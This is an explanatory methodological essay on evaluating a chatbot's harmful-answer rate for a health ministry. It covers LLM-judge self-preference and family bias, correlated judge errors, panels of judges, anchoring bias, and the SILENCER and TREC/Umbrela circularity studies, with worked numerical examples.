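The chatbot in the earlier example gives harmful answers to 10% of plain requests and 40% of coded ones. Model A, also from that example, writes only 5% of its prompts in coded language. It flags 90% of the harmful answers to plain prompts but 40% of those to coded prompts. Model B handles the local idiom somewhat better. It writes 25% of its prompts in coded language, and flags 80% of the harmful answers to plain prompts and 70% of those to coded ones. The native speakers' prompts are 40% coded, as in real use. Neither model flags harmless answers.

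| Prompts by | Labels by model A | Labels by model B | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9.35% | 9.00% | 11.5% |
| Model B | 10.75% | 13.00% | 17.5% |
| Native speakers | 11.80% | 16.00% | 22.0% |

The ministry would see only the two columns of labels, since it needs human labels to learn the true rates.

The two judges differ by 4.2 points on the native speakers' prompts. If the ministry had written all its prompts with model A and then tried model B as a second judge, the rate would have fallen only from 9.35% to 9.00%, and the ministry would probably have concluded that the choice of judge made no difference.

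The author-by-judge interaction measures how much the difference between the judges depends on who wrote the prompts. Write R(A, B) for the rate on model A's prompts with model B's labels. Then:

interaction = [R(A, A) − R(A, B)] − [R(B, A) − R(B, B)]

In the table, this is (9.35 − 9.00) − (10.75 − 13.00) = 2.6 points. The matched pairs, in which one model does both jobs, average 11.175%, and the unmatched pairs average 9.875%. The difference between these averages is 1.3 points, half of the 2.6.

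Measured harm is higher for the matched pairs than for the unmatched ones, even though every figure in the table is too low. This is because each model writes relatively more of the prompts whose harmful answers it is good at recognising. A pipeline can therefore have a high matched rate and still badly underestimate harm.

The formula for the interaction makes the reason clearer. Let s be the share of an author's prompts that are of a given type, and f the share of responses to that type that a judge flags. If prompts of the same type are equally likely to draw harmful answers whoever wrote them, the interaction is the sum over all types of:

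(s for model A − s for model B) × (f for model A − f for model B)

Model A flags 9% of the responses to plain prompts and 16% of those to coded prompts, while model B flags 8% and 28%. The plain prompts contribute 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 points to the interaction, and the coded prompts contribute −0.20 × −12 = 2.4 points. The interaction would be zero if the two authors wrote the same mix of prompts, or if the two judges flagged the same share of every type.

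### Reading the pattern

| What the table contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One judge flags more than the other, by about the same amount for every author | One judge is stricter. Human labels are needed to tell which is more accurate. |
| One author's prompts give higher rates with both judges | The authors wrote different tests, so at least one has a coverage error. |
| Matched pairs give higher rates than unmatched pairs | Each model avoids cases it labels badly, or labels a response by what its own prompt was meant to provoke. |
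| Matched pairs give lower rates than unmatched pairs | Each model overlooks harm in answers to its own prompts, for instance because it believes the same false claim as the target. |
| The native speakers' prompts give higher rates than both models' prompts | Both models leave out requests that the target handles badly. |
| All the rates are similar | The pipeline may be sound, or the two models may share a gap. |

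An interaction can also arise without circularity. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 10% on one author's prompts and 20% on the other's, and the two judges catch 90% and 60% of harmful answers of every type. The measured rates are then 9% and 6% for the first author and 18% and 12% for the second, which gives an interaction of −3 points even though neither judge treats its own prompts differently. The ratio of the judges' rates is 1.5 for both authors, so comparing ratios as well as differences shows that the interaction here is not a sign of circularity.

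In the ministry's table the ratios are 1.04 and 0.83, and each judge flags more responses than the other on the prompts it wrote. A difference in overall sensitivity cannot change which judge flags more from one set of prompts to the other, but a difference in how often the judges flag harmless answers could. The ministry therefore still needs to read the responses on which the judges disagree.

If the judges' mistakes are independent within each type, they will disagree on about 7% of the responses to model B's prompts. Nearly three quarters of those disagreements will involve coded prompts, though these make up only a quarter of the set. A native speaker who reads the disagreements should quickly see what the two models handle differently.

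*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) includes a table of this kind for an unrelated target. The average scores were 99.5% and 89.6% for the matched pairs and 96.0% and 97.7% for the unmatched ones. These scores are too close to the maximum for the interaction to mean much.

With more than two authors or judges, a single interaction figure no longer summarises the table. Researchers can then use generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to model judges and separates differences that move all scores up or down from differences that change the order of the responses. The first kind doesn't affect a ranking, but it does affect the rate the ministry wants. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives formulas for estimating how much variation comes from each source when every judge scores every response.

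### How many prompts the test needs

A bootstrap shows how much of the interaction could be due to the choice of prompts. The researcher resamples each author's prompts with replacement, keeping the number of prompts the same, and recalculates the interaction. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give a 95% confidence interval. Each prompt must keep both judges' labels, because the judges saw the same response. If a model wrote several prompts from one scenario, the researcher should resample whole scenarios, since near-copies add little information.

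Interactions take a lot of data to detect. With 500 prompts per author, the interval around the 2.6 points in the example would run from about −0.3 to 5.5, again assuming independent mistakes within each type. With 1,250 prompts per author, it would run from about 0.8 to 4.4, and the test would detect an interaction of this size about 80% of the time. Model-written prompts are inexpensive, so samples of this size are practical. If a test with only 100 prompts per author finds no significant interaction, that is very weak evidence that there is none.

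The native speakers' set can be smaller if the judge is good enough. The true gap between the two sets is 10.5 points. With 300 of the native speakers' prompts and 1,250 of model A's, model B's labels would give a gap of 7.0 points, with a margin of error of about 4.4. Model A's labels would give a gap of only 2.45 points, with a margin of about 4.0, so they would probably not reveal what was missing from model A's prompts.

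The bootstrap measures only how much the result would vary with different prompts. Two models are too few to estimate how much it would vary with a different pair of models.

### Gaps that the models share

Crossing authors with judges can reveal only errors that the models don't share. If model B had exactly the same weaknesses as model A, all four author-judge combinations would give 9.35%, and the interaction would be zero. That is an extreme case, but models do share many errors.

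The native speakers' prompts would raise the rate only to 11.8% with either judge, so the ministry would also need people to label the responses to those prompts.

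## Choosing a judge that is independent of the prompt author

The usual remedy for circularity is to use a judge from a different model family than the prompt author. A family is a group of models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen models, that share much of their design and training data. This reduces the judge's bias towards familiar text, but it helps much less with gaps in knowledge, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

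### Self-preference and its possible causes

Most research on the independence of judges concerns self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own responses higher. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that this happens because the judge recognises the text as its own. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

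The researchers also told the judges who had written each summary, then swapped the names. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary that carried their own name, but on the other set the swap made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognizing its own writing causes a model to prefer it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges favour any text they find probable, whoever wrote it. They measured how probable a text was by its perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive word. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and the preference was about as strong for another model's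 responses as for their own.

If a judge favours its own responses because it recognises them, any model other than the target can serve as the judge. But if it favours them because the text is familiar, it may also favour responses from models in the same family or models trained on similar text.

### Uncertainty that looks like bias

Wataoka and colleagues also measured GPT-4's self-preference against human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. They took the difference, 0.520, as the size of the bias.

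But a model that answers a question badly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better. A judge that chose at random would agree with people half the time, which is not far from 42.5%, so some of the apparent bias may be uncertainty.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured again. If a judge votes for its own bad answers 50% of the time and for other models' bad answers 45% of the time, only 5 percentage points can be due to self-preference.

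They applied this control to the designs of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the news-summary test of Panickssery and colleagues, the effect reversed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about 20 points less likely to vote for their own poor summaries than for other models' poor summaries.

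The preference varied widely around the average. On a set of mathematics problems, most models had almost no preference left after correction, but Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points, down from 54.1% before correction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference. Larger models tended to retain more of it, so 10.4% is probably too low an estimate for the models that people usually choose as judges.

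The control is also imperfect because two bad answers may not be equally bad. For open-ended tasks, other models decided which answer was worse. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), one of the four studies, used judgments from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its standard, and lists this as a limitation. Any mistake those three models share becomes part of the measured bias.

For the health ministry, uncertainty matters more than self-preference, because its judge never labels its own responses. A judge that cannot answer a question about medicines in Swahili slang will probably label every chatbot's answers to it badly, and a model from another developer with the same gap in knowledge would do no better. In the crossed test described earlier, model B was the better judge of the native speakers' prompts because it knew more of the idiom, not because of who developed it.

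### Measuring favouritism against human ratings

If people have rated the same responses, a regression can separate favouritism from real differences in quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, modelled the score a judge gives to a response roughly as:

judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias

Leniency is how generously the judge scores in general, and the slope is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self-bias term applies only when the judge scores its own response, and the family term only when it scores another model from its family. If leniency and family bias are zero, the slope is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25, then the judge gives a response that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

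Nine models each answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 responses. Three trained raters and the same nine models scored each response on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

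These effects were small. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the self-bias was about the same size. A bias this small can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores, but it would change a reported rate of harmful answers very little unless many scores lay near the cut-off.

The human ratings were noisy, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.28, although all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. If the raters miss a real difference in quality, that difference can appear as bias in the regression. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with average scores from unrelated models in place of the human scores, and the results were similar. This makes rater noise a less likely explanation for the measured bias, but it cannot rule out a scoring tendency that all the models share and people don't.

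Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family preference with four families of open models. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. This table has the average share of the vote that each family's responses received:

| Family that wrote the responses | Vote from its own family's judge | Average vote from the other three judges |
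|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

Each family did between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points better with its own judge. The table compares different judges on the same responses. Comparing a single judge's votes across families is misleading because the families' responses differ in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, but Qwen's responses were also the strongest, so the 16-point gap is not all bias. The same calculation shows no bias for Yi, the weakest family.

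Uncertainty could also explain part of this, because a Yi judge that voted at random would give Yi about half the votes, close to the observed 0.497. Random votes cannot explain the Qwen result, because they would have moved Qwen's share down towards 0.5, but it rose to 0.620.

The results also support familiarity as a cause. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in text from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this in a regression, the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this is an association, since something else could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated.

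### Related through training data

A judge can also favour a target from another family if the target was trained on the judge's responses. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on 30,000 responses by GPT-4o and another copy on responses by Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two copies' answers to new questions.

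The preference leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the score for that student is 20%. The published score is the average of the two students' scores.

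| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Using a close relative as the judge therefore removes more than half of the effect, and using a distant one removes most of it. The distant relatives were also older and weaker judges, which may partly explain the low score. The effect does not always appear even when the judge wrote the training data. The score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two judges.

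The judges could not pick out their own students' answers better than chance, so a judge can favour related text without recognising it. Style explains much of the effect, since the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits.

The ministry should ask which models wrote training data for its chatbot. Human-written Swahili text is scarce, so the developer may well have used model-written text, and a judge from the same family as the model that wrote it could be too lenient toward the chatbot. This is hard to check because developers often do not disclose their training data.

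### Two sizes of the same family

Some pipelines use a smaller model for one role and a larger model from the same family for the other. Chang and colleagues did this for their lexicon of Chinese dialect terms. DeepSeek V4 Flash helped select the terms, and the more capable DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the result. They call this "partial independence", which seems fair. The larger model may know terms that the smaller one doesn't, but if the developer's training data contained little of the dialect, both models will share that gap.

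Chang and colleagues' human check could not show how independent the two models were, because all 46 terms it covered were dialect, so V4 Pro had no wrong term to catch. The software can also use a judge from another model family, but they had not yet tried that.

### Errors that different families share

Even an impartial judge can make the same mistakes as the prompt author. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

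All nine models were wrong about 51 pairs, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, all nine would almost never be wrong about the same pair.

Kohli summarised the overlap as a number of effective votes. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, this is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The correlation between the judges' errors is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges always fail on the same items. Here it averaged 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

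Using judges from different model families helped surprisingly little. The correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same developer and averaged 0.39 between models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93.

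Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Model family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. A panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Neither experiment involved a low-resource language, where the overlap between families could be larger because all developers draw on the same small supply of text.

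### Panels of judges

A panel combines the labels of several judges, usually by majority vote. In Kohli's test, the panel was right about 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge about 71.8%. On another set of sentence pairs, the panel did clearly worse, with 77.7% against 84.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. The panel in *SynthAVE* did beat every individual judge, so a panel can help, but one should not expect nine judges to give nine times the evidence. A panel's make-up also affects its verdicts. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two competing models, 18.5% of the verdicts differed from those of a panel balanced across their four families.

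Majority voting can also catch fewer positives than a single judge when each judge misses most of them, because the judges who flag a positive are usually outvoted. Suppose each judge flags 40% of the harmful answers to coded prompts, as model A did in the earlier example. Even if their errors were independent, a majority of three would flag only 35%, and a majority of nine only 27%.

A lower threshold works better here. If one flag out of three is enough to label an answer harmful, the panel catches 78% of the harmful answers but also raises more false alarms. If each judge has a specificity of 0.95, the panel's falls to about 0.86. The gain in detection and the loss in specificity are both smaller when the judges make the same errors.

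*Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports how 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Majority voting reduced the largest error in any model's estimated quality only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback when at least 4 of the 14 judges objected reduced that error to 2.8%.

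The right threshold depends on the judges and the task, so choosing one requires human labels. Those labels can also be used to estimate each judge's error rates and correct for them. When AICET did this with five sets of human-labelled feedback, the largest error fell to 1.2%.

### When the same model may do both jobs

Some practitioners think an independent judge is often unnecessary. In *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?*, Hamel Husain (2025) argues that using the same model is "usually fine" because labelling a response is a different task from writing one, and developers can usually refine a narrow yes-or-no judge until it matches human labels. He recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a held-out set of human-labelled responses, and trying another model only if the match is poor. Adding a provider can take a company considerable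 effort.

His question is about a judge that labels its own responses, but the argument also applies to a judge that wrote the prompts. It is a good argument, because a judge's accuracy matters more than its family, and the results of Roytburg and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like self-preference is poor accuracy. But the usual held-out set consists of responses from the same test, which makes it too easy for a judge that wrote the test's prompts. In the earlier example, the model would have passed a check on its own prompts, where its sensitivity was 81%, but its sensitivity on real requests was 54%.

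To address the concern about circularity, the held-out set must include responses to prompts that the model neither wrote nor filtered. Real users or native speakers should supply these prompts, which should include the kinds of request the model tends to leave out. The ministry should calculate sensitivity separately for plain and coded prompts, because a judge can have high overall sensitivity and still miss most of the harm in one group. The raters should apply a rule written by a person, without seeing the judge's labels. Nobody should have used these responses to refine the judge's instructions.

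A model that passes this check is an acceptable judge even though it wrote the prompts. The check does not make the model's prompts representative, so the coverage error remains.

### The choices and their costs

Human labelling is the main expense. AICET's five labelled sets took about 200 hours, or roughly six and a half minutes per response. At that pace, labelling 300 responses would take about 33 hours and labelling 1,000 about 110. The options below are in order of preference:

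| Judge | Extra cost | Main remaining risk in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers label every response | About 110 hours for 1,000 responses | Mistakes and disagreements among the raters |
| A model unrelated to the prompt author and the target, checked on people's prompts | About 33 hours for 300 responses, and perhaps a new provider | Errors on kinds of request missing from the check |
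| The prompt author, with the same check | About 33 hours | The same, and more serious if the check omits what the model also omits |
| A panel from several families, with no human check | One more set of labels per judge | Errors that the families share |
| One model from another family, with no human check | Perhaps a new provider | Shared errors, and no way to tell how accurate the judge is |
| A larger model from the prompt author's family, with no human check | A higher price per label | Gaps in the developer's training data |
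| The prompt author, with no human check | None | All of the above |

A judge whose labels have been checked against human raters is preferable to an unchecked one, whatever model family it comes from, because a check measures the judge's errors, while switching families removes an unknown share of them. Among checked judges, the ministry should choose the one that most accurately labels responses to the native speakers' prompts. If two are about equally accurate, the one unrelated to the model that wrote the prompts is safer, because its errors on unchecked kinds of request are somewhat less likely to match the gaps in the prompts.

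## Dividing the writing of the test among models and people

A better judge reduces only the label error. To reduce the coverage error, the ministry has to change who writes the prompts. It can also change who decides what counts as harmful, and how much it tells the judge about the prompt author's intentions. Some of these measures are free, while others take many hours of clinicians' and native speakers' time.

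### Hiding the intended label and fixing the rule

A model that writes test prompts often adds a note on what each one should provoke, such as "expected: unsafe dose". If the judge's input includes the note, the judge may repeat it instead of labelling the response. Deleting the note before judging is easy and reduces the label error.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how much seeing an earlier score changes the scores a model gives. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that gave an earlier score. That score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The note also described the text as a revision, so the number may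 not account for the whole drop.

In a second test, on a company's data with human labels, a wrong label in the note changed 10.18% of the judge's correct verdicts to that wrong label. In the ministry's first example, the judge correctly labelled 855 harmless answers. If a note saying "harmful" changed the same share of those verdicts, the judge would flag 87 more harmless answers, and the reported rate would rise from 12.5% to about 21%. Warning the judge to disregard the note helped somewhat on the company's data but did not reduce the overall effect on scores, so removing the note is safer.

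It also matters whether the judge is asked to label a response or to check a label it is shown. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied systems that decide whether two database entries refer to the same thing. They asked models to rate how well the evidence supported a decision, and calculated the chance that a correct decision scored higher than an incorrect one. This ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. When the models had to make the decision themselves without seeing one, the equivalent figure was 0.93 to 0.95 for medical terms and 0.98 to 1.00 for one system's entries with distinctive names. Rating a decision and making one are different tasks, so seeing the decision may not explain the whole gap. Still, the ministry should ask its judge "Is this response harmful?" rather than "Is the label 'harmful'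 correct?"

The judge also needs its own instructions. If the ministry pastes the prompt author's brief into them, the judge gets the same hints about what to expect. The judge should see only the labelling rule, the prompt and the response, in a fresh session. This reduces label errors caused by the hints, but not errors caused by a wrong definition of harm that appears in both sets of instructions.

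The ministry should settle the labelling rule before it sees the responses, or it may adjust the rule until the results look right. This is hard because people tend to refine their standards as they label. As a compromise, the ministry can draft the rule on responses to a few dozen pilot prompts, freeze it, and then run the test on new prompts. This reduces label errors caused by a shifting standard.

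### Several models as authors

The next cheapest step is to have several models write the test. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a test favours the model that wrote it, then tried to remove that advantage. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote questions with an answer key, and all seven took every test.

Some tests are harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias here means the difference between this ratio on the model's own test and on a human-made one:

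self-bias = (model's accuracy ÷ reference average, on its own test) − (model's accuracy ÷ reference average, on the human-made test)

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%. On the human-made test, it scores 50% and the reference models also average 50%. Its self-bias is 66/60 − 50/50 = 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The human-made tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro, are an imperfect standard because some models had probably been trained on their questions. A statistical check flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Such training distorts the figures for individual models but not the averages, because the seven models were also the reference group, so their ratios on the human-made test always average exactly 1.

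To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time:

- For wrong labels, the model supplied the answer key to human-written questions.
- For question domain, the model's own questions stayed, but o3-mini, an OpenAI model, reworded them and supplied the answers.
- For language style, the model reworded human-written questions, and the human answer key stayed.

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
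|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Language style | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects. That sum is 0.137 in mathematics and 0.068 in language understanding, more than the self-bias, so the effects overlap. The question-domain figures are the least certain because o3-mini replaced human annotators, and any mistakes it shares with the prompt author would affect these figures.

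Yuan and colleagues also prove that models' answers match their own answer keys at least as often, on average, as they match keys drawn from the whole group.

### The four steps in Silencer

Silencer tries to remove each cause in turn and then combines the tests:

1. **Merged attributes.** Each model lists attributes that a question can have, such as its topic or the number of reasoning steps, with possible values for each. Every model then sees all the lists, merges the best entries and writes its questions from the result. This targets question domain.
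2. **Cross-paraphrase.** A randomly chosen model from the group rewords each question, so that no test keeps a single author's style.
3. **Label calibration.** All the models answer each question and explain their reasoning. The question's author compares the answers and decides whether to change its key.
4. **Weighted ensemble.** The final test draws more questions from the authors whose tests seem least biased.

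With no human-made test for comparison, the fourth step uses the group's combined result instead. All the tests start with equal weight. The algorithm averages each model's relative performance over the tests, then calculates how well each test's results correlate with that average. It gives more weight to tests with a higher correlation and repeats the calculation until the weights settle.

The researchers then compared the scores of a larger group of models on the generated tests and on the human-made ones. In mathematics, the results were:

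| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-made test |
|---|---|---|
| One author | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| After steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| After steps 1 to 3, pooled in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| After all four steps | 0.014 | 0.939 |

The third task was commonsense reasoning. Averaged across the three tasks and two methods of generating questions, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 and correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The full procedure used about 30% more tokens.

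Most of the improvement came from pooling. Self-bias fell partly because a model that wrote one seventh of the questions can gain an advantage on only that seventh, so the higher correlation is better evidence that the test improved. Weighting added little when there were few authors. Replacing equal shares with weighted ones raised the correlation from 0.909 to 0.912 with three authors, and from 0.937 to 0.955 with seven.

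By o3-mini's estimate, label calibration raised the share of correct answer keys only slightly, from 87.7% to 89.2%, so more than one key in ten was still wrong. Experts would have to check the keys to find the remaining errors.

All three tasks have answers that are right or wrong, and the models being tested also wrote the questions. The ministry's test has no answer key, and its chatbot writes none of the prompts, so the exact shares of wrong labels, domain and style do not apply to it. Pooling probably still helps, at least for comparing chatbots.

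Pooling helps less when the goal is to estimate a rate. In the earlier example, model A writes 5% of its prompts in coded language and model B writes 25%. If each writes half the test, 15% of the prompts are coded and the true rate of harmful answers is 14.5%. The rate on real requests is 22%, so the pooled test is closer than model A's prompts alone (11.5%) but further away than model B's (17.5%). Pooling reduces the risk of relying on the model whose prompts give the worst estimate, but, like the diversity filter, it cannot supply requests that none of the models write.

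Weighting could make this worse. If six models avoid coded language and a seventh uses it, the seventh model's test may give different results from the others and so receive less weight. Equal shares are therefore safer for a test of harmful answers.

### Matching the mix of real requests

People can improve the prompts without writing any. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the design company Canva tests its search tool. Privacy rules keep developers from reading users' queries and documents, so a model generates both, using anonymous statistics about real use. Canva still tests promising changes on real users afterwards.

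The ministry could have a native speaker sort a few hundred real messages into plain and coded. If 40% are coded, the ministry can weight the test results so that coded prompts count for 40%. With accurate labels, model A's prompts would then give the correct rate of 22%. Weighting removes the coverage error if the model's coded prompts are as likely to draw harmful answers as real ones. It doesn't correct the label error, so with model A's own labels the weighted rate would be only 11.8%.

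Weighting also needs enough coded prompts. With 50 in a test of 1,000, the margin of error on the weighted rate is about 5.5 points. If the ministry instead asks the model for 400 coded prompts and 600 plain ones, the margin falls to about 2.4 points. Native speakers should check that the extra prompts use coded language that people actually use.

### Prompts written or reviewed by people

People can also write seed prompts, which a model then expands into many variations. Anthropic's internal audit similarly starts from scenario descriptions that people mostly wrote by hand. Seeds reduce the coverage error in topics and situations, but the model still chooses the wording and may replace a local expression with standard Swahili. The instructions should require it to keep such expressions unchanged, and a speaker should read a sample of the variations.

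Translating existing English prompts is another inexpensive option. It is a reasonable way to compare a chatbot's performance across languages, because every language gets the same questions, but a poor way to estimate how often Swahili speakers receive harmful answers. An English prompt set will mention medicines sold in English-speaking countries and be written with those countries' health services in mind. It will not contain a Swahili street name for a drug, and a translator has no reason to add one.

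Pombal and colleagues may have run into this problem when they tested human-written questions. The questions helped in English but not in French, where they were machine translations. One comparison cannot show that translation was the cause.

Having native speakers write prompts from scratch reduces the coverage error most directly. The brief should describe situations, such as a parent with a feverish child, but leave out sample sentences, which the writers might copy. The writers should differ in age and region, because a group of university students may know little of the slang that older farmers use. If a speaker writes 20 prompts an hour, 300 prompts take 15 hours, less than half the 33 hours needed to label the responses.

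If that is too expensive, speakers can review model-written prompts instead. Review removes unnatural prompts but cannot add missing ones. Like filtering by a model, it can also increase the coverage error. Suppose the model writes 950 plain prompts and 50 coded ones, and reviewers reject 5% of the plain prompts and 30% of the coded ones. Coded prompts then fall from 5% of the test to 3.7%.

In this example, reviewers reject 30% of the coded prompts, a clear sign that the model writes them badly, but the overall rejection rate is about 6%, which would look reassuring in a published evaluation. The ministry should therefore record the rejection rate and the reasons for each type of prompt. Reviewers should replace each rejected prompt with one of the same type, so that the review does not change the mix.

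### Systems that use the judge's own method

Even with good prompts, an evaluation can go wrong if the system being tested already uses the judge's method. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have examined this circularity closely. At TREC, an annual competition for search systems, people traditionally decide which documents are relevant to each query. In 2024 a language-model judge called Umbrela labelled them as well. Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues found that 75 systems ranked in nearly the same order under the human and automatic labels, and concluded that such a judge could replace people.

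In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) argued that the agreement would weaken once systems adopted the judge's method. One competing team had deliberately built such a system, using GPT-4o to judge candidate documents and put the highest-rated ones first. It ranked 5th by Umbrela's labels but 28th by human labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system did this. They reordered each system's results by Umbrela's labels and ranked the systems again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Among the top 60 systems, tau between the human and automatic rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning the rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems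 scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels.

The reordering also improved the systems according to human labels, so the judge's method was useful. But Umbrela greatly overstated the systems' quality and could no longer pick out the best ones. This is an extreme case, because the simulated systems used the exact labels that later determined their scores. Some disagreement about the top systems may also be due to chance, because people had labelled the results of only 27 queries.

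The same thing could happen to the ministry. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, and its developer adds a filter that blocks 80% of them. The true rate falls to 2%. If the ministry's judge uses the same model and rule as the filter, it will miss exactly the answers that the filter missed, and the ministry would wrongly conclude that the rate is zero. Before choosing a judge, the ministry should ask which models the developer uses to filter answers.

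### Facts that people define

As a remedy, these researchers favour taking the main decision away from the judge model. For each prompt, experts list facts, called nuggets in information retrieval, that a good response should contain or avoid. For the parent with the feverish toddler, a clinician might require "warns against giving the adult tablet" and forbid "recommends an adult dose". The model only checks whether each fact appears in the response.

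This reduces the label error that comes from a wrong idea of harm, because clinicians now define harm. It helps less when the judge misinterprets the language, since a model that can't link a drug's street name to the drug can't apply facts about that drug. It doesn't change the coverage error.

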